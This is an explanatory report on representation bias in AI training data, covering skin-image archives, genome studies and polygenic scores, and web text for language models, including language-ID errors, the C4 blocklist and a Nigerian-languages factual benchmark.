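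Collecting faces to test a system is easier to defend than collecting them to train one, because a few thousand paid volunteers can reveal a large gap in error rates. Some laws now call for tests that report errors separately for each group. But a test only protects people if a bad result can stop a system from being used, and the British police forces went back to the lower threshold after learning about the bias. In June 2020, during protests over police violence, three of the companies in the American audits limited sales regardless of their error rates. IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until there was a federal law governing the technology.

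## Medical data: skin images and genetic databases

Most medical images and genetic data come from people of European descent. A developer can fill gaps in a face dataset by paying volunteers for new pictures, but most medical images come from records that doctors made while treating patients, and genetic databases depend on who joined a study.

### How a skin image reaches an archive

A picture of a mole enters a research archive only if the patient gets an appointment, a doctor thinks the mole is worth photographing, and the clinic publishes its pictures. Many archives also require a biopsy, in which a doctor removes tissue for a laboratory to examine.

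HAM10000, one of the most widely used collections, has 10,015 pictures taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument held against the skin. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018) describe its two sources in *The HAM10000 dataset*. One is a Vienna hospital department that receives patients at high risk of melanoma, the most dangerous common skin cancer. The other is a skin cancer practice in Queensland, Australia, where many patients have severe sun damage. All the Queensland pictures came with a laboratory report. The Vienna pictures also include harmless lesions that had no biopsy, if they had stayed unchanged during monitoring or two experts agreed on the diagnosis.

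The collection's makers excluded lesions without pigment and lesions under the nails, a site that accounts for a larger share of melanomas in people with darker skin. Their seven diagnostic categories cover more than 95% of the pigmented lesions that the two clinics see, but not eczema or infections, which many other clinics see often. Even so, *Improved CNN with BiLSTM model for early melanoma and skin lesion classification* describes the collection's variety as reflecting real-world clinical situations.

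Larger archives have similar gaps. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2026) combines 1.1 million images from 29 public datasets. The two darkest of the six Fitzpatrick skin types account for 5.8% of the images but 43.8% of the world's dermatology visits, a representation ratio of 0.13. Children make up 3.0% of the images, compared with 31.2% in the global baseline. Almost all the datasets come from North America, Western Europe and Australia.

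Fewer than 3% of the images had a recorded skin type, so a model estimated the rest. In a check on 150 cases, five dermatologists agreed with the model's estimates of patient characteristics more than with one another. The 5.8% amounts to about 66,000 images, but counting images by skin type alone overstates coverage, because the number of diseases shown on dark skin has hardly changed while the number shown on light skin has kept growing.

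### The Stanford benchmark

In *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021), Daneshjou, Voldrahalli and colleagues at Stanford introduced Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a test set with a laboratory diagnosis for every lesion. They searched ten years of Stanford records for biopsies of Black patients and matched each lesion with one from a light-skinned patient of the same sex and similar age, with the same diagnosis where possible. The first version had 440 images. The final version, from 2022, has 656, according to *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023).

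The researchers tested three models on the first version. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a random malignant lesion a higher risk score than a random benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Model | AUC on its original test set | DDI, lighter skin | DDI, darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
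| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Model trained on HAM10000 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

At its usual cut-off, DeepDerm detected 69% of the cancers on lighter skin and 23% of those on darker skin. ModelDerm's training data included Asian as well as white patients, and its AUC gap between lighter and darker skin disappeared when the researchers left out rare diseases. The other two models still did worse on darker skin.

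All three models also lost much of their accuracy on lighter skin, so skin tone can't explain the whole decline. Even the benign lesions in DDI had looked suspicious enough for a doctor to biopsy. DDI's pictures were ordinary close-up photographs, whereas HAM10000 contains only dermatoscope images.

Daneshjou and colleagues also retrained DeepDerm with three methods designed to make accuracy more even across groups. The training images had no skin-type labels, so the methods balanced performance across source datasets instead. None significantly narrowed the gap between skin types. The team concluded that the problem was the lack of diverse training data, but the experiment didn't test whether the same methods would work with skin-type labels.

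### Why matching the source population may not be enough

Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues (2025) report in *Predictive Representativity* that about 5% of HAM10000 images show darker skin. They estimated this share in earlier work because the dataset does not record skin type. They argue that it may match the source population, citing a ratio of about 22 lighter-skinned people to one darker-skinned person. That ratio seems to compare melanoma rates rather than numbers of residents, so it is weak evidence of a match. Even a proportional sample can have too few examples of a small group.

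They propose judging representativity by a model's predictions instead of by the make-up of its data. Their measure, also called predictive representativity (PR), takes the average disagreement between predictions and true outcomes in a group and subtracts the average for everyone. If a wrong prediction counts as 1 and a correct one as 0,

PR = error rate in the group − error rate in the whole population

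A positive value means the model does worse for the group. In a practical audit, experts can replace the error rate with a measure such as accuracy, where higher is better, so a negative value means worse performance. A model that works well overall in a new population passes if the difference for each group stays within a tolerance the experts choose.

The researchers trained five standard image models on HAM10000 and tested them on 165 dermatoscope images from Bogotá, Colombia. Of these, 107 showed lighter skin (types I to III) and 58 darker skin (types IV to VI). ResNet50 had the highest overall accuracy.

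| ResNet50 | Everyone | Lighter skin | Darker skin | PR, darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 78.0% | 89.7% | 48.4% | −29.6 points |
| Sensitivity | 86.7% | 88.6% | 78.9% | −7.8 points |
| Specificity | 64.2% | 71.4% | 59.0% | −5.2 points |
| Accuracy | 77.6% | 84.1% | 65.5% | −12.1 points |

Sensitivity is the share of malignant lesions that the model detects, and specificity is the share of benign lesions that it labels benign. Precision is the share of lesions it labels malignant that are in fact malignant. Morales-Forero and colleagues emphasise the gap in precision, which was large and statistically significant for all five models.

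Most of that gap comes from the mix of lesions in the test set. The percentages imply that 79 of the 107 lesions on lighter skin were malignant, compared with 19 of the 58 on darker skin. A model makes more false alarms where there are more benign lesions to misjudge, even if it judges each kind of lesion equally well. If 74% of the lesions on darker skin had also been malignant, and sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same, precision there would have been about 84% and the gap would have been five points instead of 41.

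The paper also interprets low precision as a danger that the model will classify cancers as benign, but low precision means more false alarms. ResNet50 missed 4 of the 19 cancers on darker skin and 9 of the 79 on lighter skin, a difference that could be due to chance. AUC, which does not depend on the share of malignant lesions, was higher on lighter skin for all five models, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

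The measure is useful because it requires developers to test a model on each group in the place where they plan to use it. The Colombian results are only weak evidence that HAM10000's mix of skin tones caused the gap, because the study had no comparison model trained on more images of darker skin.

### Skin tone, missing diseases and current models

Many clinics with darker-skinned patients also treat different diseases. Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of skin tone and disease in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each diagnosis so that common ones don't dominate. A model trained on skin cancer images scored 0.62 on familiar diagnoses and 0.21 on seven broad categories of mostly unfamiliar diagnoses, where guessing would score 0.14. On the DDI dataset, its scores for the best and worst skin-tone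 groups differed by only 0.14, and its score was lowest for the lightest skin.

The study is good evidence that adding darker skin to a cancer dataset won't produce a model that recognises eczema. The comparison with skin tone is less certain. The DDI task has two possible answers, so guessing scores 0.5 and a gap of 0.14 is a larger part of the useful range. Each skin-tone group had only 55 to 77 test images, too few to establish which group the model performs worst on. Leaving diseases out of a dataset is also a form of representation bias, so the study changes which data to collect first more than it weakens the case for collecting data.

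The skin-tone gap persists across studies. In *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, Tjiu and Lu (2025) pooled the six studies that reported results by skin type and found an average AUC of 0.89 for types I to III and 0.82 for types IV to VI. Differences in disease mix or body site could contribute to the gap. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* warns that published studies of dermatoscope images rarely let researchers separate these factors from pigmentation.

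Results vary across models. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, did about equally well on the lightest and darkest skin types. Adding worked examples to its prompt made it better on darker skin and worse on lighter skin, so the gap can depend on how people use a model as well as on its training. In *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025), two medical models, MedGemma 1.5 and LLaVA-Med, scored lowest on the darkest skin type, at 28.1% and 9.8%.

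Newer models can come close to individual dermatologists on average. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) compared three inexpensive models with dermatologists on 78 cases. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave the same first diagnosis as a pair of dermatologists 29.1% of the time, compared with 28.6% for a third dermatologist. On a looser measure of agreement, it was six points behind the third dermatologist. Only about 18 of the patients reported one of the two darkest skin types, too few for a reliable comparison by skin tone.

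### A tool for finding hidden shortcuts

In July 2026, ICT&amp;health reported on G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for finding hidden bias in medical training data. The tool looks for shortcuts, which are features that predict the diagnosis in a dataset but have no medical connection with it. The Jerusalem Post gives the example of a dataset from a cancer clinic and a general skin clinic. The cancer clinic often puts a ruler beside a growth, so a model can learn to treat rulers as a sign of cancer. It may then miss cancers in photographs that patients take at home.

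*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that gives two scores to each recorded attribute, such as age or image size. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the diagnosis. Detectability measures how well a separate model can work out the attribute from the image, after allowing for what the diagnosis reveals. An attribute that scores high on both could be a shortcut, but a doctor has to decide whether it has a legitimate medical connection with the disease.

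Suppose a cancer clinic and a general clinic each supply 1,000 images, and 90% of the cancer clinic's images show malignant lesions, compared with 10% of the general clinic's. Knowing the clinic removes about 53% of the uncertainty about the diagnosis, so its utility is high. Suppose also that only 20 of the 2,000 images show darker skin, and half of those show malignant lesions, as in the rest of the dataset. Knowing the skin tone reveals nothing about the diagnosis, so its utility is zero, even though darker skin is almost absent from the dataset.

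The researchers tested the tool on ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin images.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Year and image size probably indicate which clinic or camera produced a picture. To estimate the possible damage, researchers added an artificial mark to the images and reversed its relation to the diagnosis in the test set. A mark with about the same utility as these attributes lowered the AUC by up to about 0.2.

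As in the invented example, the zero for skin colour does not rule out representation bias in the dataset. The researchers also left out images with missing attributes. G-AUDIT can find misleading patterns that a count of patients would miss, but developers still need that count and separate test results for each group.

### Genome studies and polygenic scores

In a genome-wide association study, researchers compare many thousands of people at millions of variants, which are places in the genome where people's DNA differs. At each variant, they test whether a particular version, or allele, is more common in people with a disease, or whether people who carry it tend to differ in a trait such as height.

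A polygenic score adds up many of these small associations to predict one person's risk or trait:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

Here x is the number of copies of an allele the person has (0, 1 or 2), and β is the study's estimate of the effect of each copy. Doctors could, for example, offer earlier treatment to someone with a high score for heart disease.

Martin, Kanai and colleagues reported in *Clinical use of current polygenic risk scores may exacerbate health disparities* (2019) that about 79% of participants in genome-wide association studies had European ancestry, compared with 16% of the world's population. Fatumo and colleagues reported in *A roadmap to increase diversity in genomic studies* (2022) that the share had risen to 86.3% by June 2021, with East Asian ancestry at 5.9%, African ancestry at 1.1% and South Asian ancestry at 0.8%. These counts can include the same volunteers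 many times, so heavy reuse of a few European databases probably explains part of the increase.

### Why a score loses accuracy in another population

People inherit DNA in long stretches, so a variant that causes an effect tends to be inherited with its neighbours. An association study may pick out any of these variants, and usually does not identify which one is causal. A neighbour that stands in for the causal variant is called a tag.

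The link between a tag and the causal variant differs between populations. Each generation reshuffles the stretches of DNA that are inherited together a little, and populations have different histories of growth, migration and mixing. These stretches tend to be shorter in African populations, so a tag chosen in Europeans often predicts the causal variant less well there.

Allele frequencies matter too. If p is the frequency of the causal allele, β its true effect and r the correlation between tag and causal variant, the variation in the trait that the tag captures is

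r² × 2p(1 − p) × β²

Suppose the true effect is identical in two populations but the other numbers differ.

| | Population studied | Another population |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the causal allele (p) | 30% | 5% |
| Strength of the link (r²) | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Variation captured | 0.378β² | 0.038β² |

The tag captures only a tenth as much variation in the second population, although the biology is the same. Conversely, an allele common in West Africa but almost absent in Europe will not appear in a European study, however large.

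Differences in environment can also make a polygenic score less accurate. Diet, medical care or infections may change the effect of an allele, or add variation to the trait so that genes explain less of the total. Mostafavi and colleagues (2020), in *Variable prediction accuracy of polygenic scores within an ancestry group*, found that accuracy varied with age, sex and social circumstances even among people of similar ancestry.

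In the best-studied cases, polygenic scores seem to lose accuracy across ancestries mostly because populations differ in how common genetic variants are and in which variants tag the causal ones. *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores in ancestry divergent populations* (2020) estimates that these differences explain 70% to 80% of the loss when researchers apply scores developed in European populations to people of African ancestry, for traits such as body mass index. Hou and colleagues (2023) compared stretches of African and European ancestry within the same people's genomes and found that the effects of common causal variants had a correlation of about 0.95, which suggests that the underlying biology is largely shared.

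### How much accuracy is lost

Martin and colleagues tested genetic scores based on European data for 17 traits, such as height and blood measurements, in people of different ancestries living in the United Kingdom. On average, the scores were about 37% less accurate for people of South Asian ancestry than for people of European ancestry, 50% less accurate for those of East Asian ancestry, and 78% less accurate for those of African ancestry.

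Polygenic scores lose accuracy gradually as genetic distance from the training data grows, although such averages suggest sharp boundaries between groups. Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, calculated each person's genetic distance from the people who supplied the training data. They applied scores trained on white British volunteers to patients in Los Angeles. Across 84 traits, the correlation between distance and accuracy averaged −0.95. Among patients of European ancestry, the scores were 14% less accurate for the most distant tenth than for the closest tenth. They were about as accurate for the closest tenth of Hispanic and Latino patients as for the most distant Europeans.

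A person's genetic distance does not reliably indicate how wrong their score will be. Ding and colleagues calculated expected accuracy from a statistical model. *Three open questions in polygenic score portability* (2025) measured actual errors for people in UK Biobank, a database of half a million British volunteers, and found that genetic distance predicted individual errors poorly. Social and economic measures predicted them about as well. For some traits related to immunity, accuracy fell almost to zero at moderate distances. The two results are compatible because average accuracy can follow a clear trend even when individual errors vary widely.

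### What more diverse data have gained

Newer methods combine association studies from several populations. PRS-CSx, for example, uses each population's pattern of links between variants and lets an allele's estimated effect differ between populations. If an association appears in two populations with different patterns, the method can also narrow down which variant is likely to be causal.

Combining studies has not removed the gap, partly because the combined data are still uneven. Yengo and colleagues (2022) studied the height of 5.4 million people, about three-quarters of them of European ancestry. The variants they found explained about 40% of the variation in height among Europeans but only about 10% to 20% in other populations.

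All of Us, an American government research programme, recruits people whom medical research has often missed. Its 2024 paper in *Nature* describes 245,388 complete genomes and reports that 46% of participants belonged to under-represented racial and ethnic minorities. A release in February 2025 raised the number of genomes to more than 414,000.

Tsuo and colleagues (2024) used the earlier release to build scores for 32 traits and diseases, with and without data from UK Biobank. The more diverse data improved some scores, especially for under-represented people, and made accuracy fall more slowly with genetic distance. But the largest dataset did not always produce the best score. In people of African ancestry, a score based on All of Us alone explained 5.5% of the variation in the number of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. Adding UK Biobank lowered this to 3.5%. Neutrophil count depends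 strongly on a variant that is common in people of African ancestry and very rare in Europeans, so the extra European data diluted the most useful information.

Clinics can also adjust genetic risk scores so that their average and spread are the same across ancestries. This stops a fixed cut-off from labelling too many people in one group as high-risk because their scores run higher. It does not make the scores better at distinguishing higher-risk from lower-risk people within the group.

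### Different remedies for images and genomes

A photograph of a rash usually shows the patient's skin tone as well as the disease. Redness can be harder to see on dark skin, but a model with enough examples can learn how the rash looks on both dark and light skin. Clinics can collect the missing pictures. Kunwor and colleagues found that a model already trained on varied skin diseases needed only about ten labelled examples per category to reach most of the accuracy it could achieve. The main difficulty is reaching patients who never see a dermatologist.

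An ordinary polygenic score gives a tag the same weight in everyone, although how well the tag predicts the causal variant can differ between populations. Adding more European volunteers would make the weight estimated from Europeans more precise without correcting it for anyone else. As with skin images, researchers therefore need data from the other populations, in this case genomes and health records. They also need methods that let the weights differ between populations or identify the causal variants. If the effects of those variants are as similar across populations as Hou and colleagues found, scores built on them should carry over much better, though differences in allele frequency and environment would still leave some gap in accuracy.

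## Web text: missing languages and filtered voices

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn mostly from text on the web. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008. It publishes a new crawl about once a month, typically with more than two billion pages, and reports that 64% of large language models have trained on its data. Something a person says in their first language reaches a model this way only if somebody writes it down and posts it online, the crawler finds the page, software recognises the language, and the developers' filters keep the text.

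### From speech to a crawled page

Only a few hundred of the world's more than 7,000 languages appear on web pages. Many of the others have few speakers left. Moorkens and Jannet (2026), in *Translation and data ethics*, cite an estimate that 44% of all languages are endangered.

Languages with millions of speakers can also be underrepresented in web text, because about two billion people are offline and some who are online can't easily type in their own language. Moorkens and Jannet describe migrant workers from Myanmar in Thailand who struggled with online translation, partly because of problems with Myanmar keyboard input.

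The crawler also misses pages. In some of its older crawls, Common Crawl started from the home pages of the top 60 million hosts and domains and followed links for up to six steps. A page that few sites link to is hard to reach this way, so the organisation added 2 million starting pages in 130 less-represented languages. In 2024, Common Crawl still said its data had "always been biased towards English content".

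Since October 2024, volunteers have suggested more starting addresses in other languages. Vaughan (2025), in *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers*, asked native speakers to check the quality of the suggested links. One address can lead to many pages, but only if sites in the same language link to each other.

### Language shares and numbers of speakers

Common Crawl uses a program called CLD2 to identify each page's main language, and publishes each language's share of pages. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated report, lists the shares for a crawl from August 2026. Amharic, an Ethiopian language with about 35 million native speakers, had 0.0046% of the pages. Gujarati, with about 65.5 million, had 0.0127%. In a crawl of two billion pages, those shares would be about 92,000 pages for Amharic and 254,000 for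 Gujarati.

Estimates of how much of the wider web is in each language vary widely. W3Techs (2026) finds English on 49.7% of websites and Hindi on less than 0.1%. *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026), from OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity online, puts English at about 20.1% of web pages and Hindi at 3.8%. The table compares these shares with rounded numbers of native speakers, out of a world population of 8.3 billion.

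| Language | Native speakers | Share of world population | Share of web | What the share counts | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 390 million | 4.7% | 49.7% | Websites (W3Techs) | 10.6 |
| English | 390 million | 4.7% | 20.1% | Web pages (OBDILCI) | 4.3 |
| Hindi | 345 million | 4.2% | Under 0.1% | Websites (W3Techs) | Under 0.03 |
| Hindi | 345 million | 4.2% | 3.8% | Web pages (OBDILCI) | 0.9 |
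| Gujarati | 65.5 million | 0.79% | 0.0127% | Crawled pages (Common Crawl) | 0.016 |
| Amharic | 35 million | 0.42% | 0.0046% | Crawled pages (Common Crawl) | 0.011 |

Hindi has close to its fair share of the web in some surveys and is nearly absent in others. Multilingual sites may explain part of the difference. OBDILCI estimates that 15% of websites are multilingual and that these offer five languages on average, so 100 sites have about 160 language versions. A survey that recorded only one language per site would miss about 60 of those versions, and Hindi may often be a second version of an English site.

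The ratios also depend on who counts as a speaker. Including second-language speakers, around 1.5 billion people speak English, which lowers its ratio to 2.7 with the W3Techs share and 1.1 with OBDILCI's. Amharic's ratio would fall further, because it has second-language speakers too. Keenable's larger claim, that 1.7 billion people are native speakers of languages that each make up less than 0.1% of the crawl, is rough, and the report gives speaker numbers for only seven of the 122 languages it counts.

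### When software mislabels a language

Developers rely on language identification software to find text in languages such as Hausa or Yorùbá. In *CommonLID* (2026), Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues tested eight such tools on web text in 109 languages, labelled by volunteers who were mostly native speakers. They scored the tools from 0 to 100 using F1, which is high only if a tool finds most of a language's text and rarely mislabels other text as that language.

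The best tool, GlotLID, averaged 60.4 on this test, and CLD2 averaged 49.5. On a standard set of clean, professionally translated sentences, GlotLID averaged 94.2. The scores on this test are low partly because no tool covers every language, and a tool scores zero on languages it doesn't cover. CLD2 averaged 79.3 on the 68 languages it covers, and GlotLID averaged 68.6 on its 96. General-purpose language models were no better. On African languages in a combined set of tests, GPT-5 scored 66.6 and GlotLID 90.6.

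Even a very low error rate can ruin the data for a rare language. Suppose 100,000 of two billion web pages are in a certain language. GlotLID's average false positive rate for African languages, the share of other text wrongly given a language's label, was 0.02%. At that rate, it would mislabel 400,000 pages as being in the rare language, so even if it found every real page, four out of five pages with the label would be wrong. The true proportion may be lower, because the test contained many related languages, while most web pages are in languages that are easier to tell apart from African ones. But when volunteers checked published web collections, they found that in a significant fraction of them, less than half the sentences were in the right language.

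The errors also affect which kinds of text get through. For most rare languages, the only text available to train these tools is religious, often the Bible. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues cite evidence that GlotLID then tends to select religious text from the web. A developer could collect thousands of pages in a language and still have almost no news, jokes or recipes.

The test is also likely to be missing the languages that software recognises worst, because the researchers used existing tools to find pages for the volunteers to label. Nobody could search billions of random pages for a rare language. The tools found hardly any pages for some volunteers to label.

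### The C4 blocklist

Filtering can remove even English text. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a collection used to train models such as T5. Its makers took the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot and kept pages that a program judged at least 99% likely to be English. They removed very short pages and lines without closing punctuation. They also deleted every page containing any word on a list of "bad" words, which cut the collection from 395 million documents to 365 million.

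The blocklist was poorly suited to filtering web text. Its creators wanted to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions, and it includes words such as "sex". When Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the deleted documents by topic, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. In a small sample checked by hand, 22% of deleted documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

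The researchers then estimated each document's variety of English, using a model trained on 60 million tweets and census data about the places the tweets came from.

| Variety of English | Share deleted by the blocklist | Share of the final C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | About 2% |

Deletion rates differ widely, but the blocklist explains little of the overall shortage. Without it, African American English would still have made up only about 0.11% of the documents. Most of the loss came earlier, from what people publish online, what the crawler collected, and perhaps the strict test for English.

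The 42% figure also depends on a model that often mislabeled web pages. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used the same model and asked three native speakers of African American Language, their term for the variety, to check a sample from C4. The annotators found features of the variety in 45% of the texts labeled with 50% to 60% confidence, but in only 23% of those labeled with more than 90% confidence. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or names of rappers. After weighting by the number of documents at each confidence level, about 42% of the labels were correct. If that holds throughout C4, the true share of African American English in the dataset is closer to 0.03%, and many of the documents with that label that the blocklist deleted were mislabeled too.

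Deas and colleagues also used another program to count grammatical features of the variety, such as "he at home" for "he is at home". All of them were less common in the collection with the blocklist than in the one without it, which supports the finding that the blocklist removed the variety disproportionately. The remaining text was also a poor guide to how people speak, because it included song lyrics and posts by companies imitating the variety. Deas and colleagues estimate that more than a quarter of these texts may be inappropriate for a model to imitate, but the annotators agreed so little on this question that the figure is weak evidence.

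### Which writing a quality classifier scores highly

Developers also use classifiers to choose "high-quality" text. For GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish books, Wikipedia articles and pages popular on Reddit from random Common Crawl pages. A page scored well if it resembled the first group. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, 2022) rebuilt this classifier and ran it on 910,000 articles from the online newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. School newspapers are useful for this test because they are all the same kind of writing, and researchers can look up what sort of area each school is in.

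Articles scored higher if they came from larger schools or from places that were more urban, wealthier or better educated. Each association was modest. On a scale from 0 to 100, articles scored one point higher where home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with degrees was 17 percentage points higher. These differences can add up. Suppose one public school has 250 students in a wholly rural county, where homes cost $100,000 and 15% of adults have degrees. Another has 2,000 students in a wholly urban county, where homes cost $800,000 and 60% of adults have degrees. The study's equation gives the urban school's articles a score about 14 points higher.

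Those characteristics explained only 14% of the variation between schools, and much of the rest probably comes from what students write about. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the election scored about 35 points higher than those about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered the score by about five points. The study did not measure how many articles a developer would discard.

The filter's scores had little to do with other ideas of quality, which weakens the argument that professional prose is worth having even if it comes mostly from wealthy places. News sites that fact-checkers rated as unreliable scored as well as reliable ones. For essays from English-language exams, the question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' marks did. Plays and poetry by Pulitzer Prize winners scored below fan fiction. The filter seems to measure how closely a text resembles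 news, books and encyclopedias, and people in some places write that way more often than people in others.

### Newer filters and collections

Stricter quality filtering can remove even more informal speech. Deas and colleagues measured the share of documents labelled as African American Language in a dozen open collections.

| Collection | Share of documents |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2, lightly filtered | 0.18% |
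| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| FineWeb-Edu, selected for educational value | 0.0009% |

FineWeb-Edu's share is about a thirtieth of FineWeb's. Some of this loss is deliberate, because FineWeb-Edu is meant for teaching models facts and reasoning. It becomes harmful if developers train a general chatbot mostly on such text and expect it to understand everyone. Most of the 16 filters that Deas and colleagues tested were more likely to keep the English associated with white Americans.

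The choice of filter greatly affects which text is flagged. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four filters on sentences from Common Crawl that mention people's gender or origin. Among the sentences that at least one filter flagged, the blocklist used for C4 flagged 76.8% of those about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people. It flagged 99.3% of those mentioning Central Americans, while a classifier used for Dolma, a newer collection, flagged 8.1%.

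These rates cover only sentences that at least one filter flagged, so they don't measure the chance that a filter will delete any given sentence about a group. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the ones the filters flagged. That suggests the filters delete far too much, but the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so it probably makes the filters look worse than they would on ordinary text.

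Some quality filters discard text that a small language model predicts poorly, on the assumption that such text is junk. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this model may have learned from very little text in a rare language. The filter can then discard ordinary writing in that language.

When a language has little web text, state media can make up a large share of it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) measured this share in FineWeb-2, the multilingual counterpart of FineWeb. State media supply 17.8% of the pages in Uyghur (a language of western China), 6.5% in Amharic and 0.2% in Chinese. State-controlled outlets supply 58.5% of the Uyghur pages from state media, or about a tenth of all Uyghur pages. Chinese state media publish far more in Chinese than in Uyghur, but there is enough other Chinese text to dilute it.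 State media aren't always propaganda, though. They supply 6.8% of the Māori pages, and none of those come from state-controlled outlets.

### Testing models on Nigeria in five languages

A model can get a question about Nigeria wrong because it never learned the fact or because it handles the question's language badly. In *NaijaFacts* (2026), Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues tried to separate these two causes. Researchers in Nigeria wrote 100 questions about population and health statistics, such as the national fertility rate, in Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, and translated them into English. The team then asked eight models the same questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. The table shows the percentage of questions about Nigeria that the six larger models answered correctly.

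| Model | English | Pidgin | Hausa | Igbo | Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 28 | 26 | 29 | 31 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28 | 26 | 21 | 25 | 24 |
| Grok 4.6 | 29 | 23 | 25 | 25 | 19 |
| Qwen3 | 18 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 17 | 14 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 15 | 17 | 13 | 9 | 5 |

Accuracy depended more on the country than on the language. Across all eight models, average accuracy in English was about 50% on questions about the United States, 49% on the United Kingdom and 20% on Nigeria. Switching to Yorùbá lowered the Nigerian score by nine points. It lowered the British and American scores by 22 to 24 points, a larger drop because the models had answered more of those questions correctly in English.

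The researchers tested whether the models had the answers but could not express them in Nigerian languages by asking questions in those languages and requesting answers in English. This changed average accuracy by less than two points in every language. The result doesn't establish that the models lack the facts, as the researchers conclude, because the models could also have failed to understand the questions. The same eight models answered 20% of the Nigerian questions correctly in English and 11% in Yorùbá, so they must have stored some facts that they failed to produce when the question was in Yorùbá.

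The size of the country gap is uncertain too. The answers to 81 of the Nigerian questions come from a single survey report, so a model that had learned that report would have done much better. The team's best model, when asked in English about all 54 African countries, scored 96% on culture and 98% on politics, but 26% on statistics. The models therefore seem weak on African statistics rather than on Africa in general.

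A country's prominence online may still explain the gap. Afolabi and colleagues also argue that it can't, because models did about equally well on the United States and the less prominent United Kingdom. But extra text helps less and less once a topic has plenty of it, so there may be enough text about the United Kingdom for these questions and too little about Nigeria.

### Can models make up for missing text?

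Models can apply some of what they learn in one language to another. Nigerian Pidgin has only about 1,600 Wikipedia articles, the fewest of the languages tested, but using it instead of English lowered scores by less than three points on average. Its vocabulary comes largely from English, so a model can interpret much of it even with little Pidgin in its training data.

The strongest models also did much better than the others in Yorùbá, which is unrelated to English. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 lost 14% to 35% of their English accuracy on the Nigerian questions, while Qwen3, Mistral Large 3 and Kimi K2.5 lost 67% to 88%. GPT-5.6 scored slightly higher in Igbo than in English, but a difference of three questions in 100 could easily be chance. These results are good evidence that a language gap can shrink, but weaker evidence of transfer between languages, because the makers of the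 strongest models may have trained them on more Nigerian text.

Extra training in a language doesn't necessarily teach a model about the places where people speak it. N-ATLaS, a small model adapted to Nigerian languages, was trained on about 200,000 instruction examples each in Igbo and Hausa. It answered 6% of the Nigerian questions correctly in Igbo and 12% in Hausa. It did slightly better in Yorùbá (8%) than in Igbo, although its developers' evaluators had rated its Igbo as more fluent.

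Whether weak language understanding or missing knowledge limits a model more depends on the subject. Afolabi and colleagues cite Afri-MCQA, a test of everyday culture in 15 African languages, which found that understanding the language was the main limitation. Models seem to have been trained on plenty of English text about African food and festivals, so the language of the question matters more for those subjects. For national statistics, better Yorùbá won't help much if the model hasn't learned the figures in any language.

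### New collections and who controls them

Native speakers can supply text and labels that automated methods miss. More than 80 people helped label web pages for CommonLID, producing 373,230 usable lines. Anyone who labelled at least 100 documents could become a co-author of the paper, which probably attracted more careful volunteers than small payments would have. But the dataset is a test of language identification and is far too small to train a large language model.

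Existing sources can also become unavailable. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues mention JW300, a collection of religious translations in many languages that researchers are no longer allowed to use. They also cite Longpre and colleagues (2024), who showed that owners are increasingly withdrawing permission to use their data, especially from the better and more popular sources. A rare language with only a few good sources could lose most of its available text this way.

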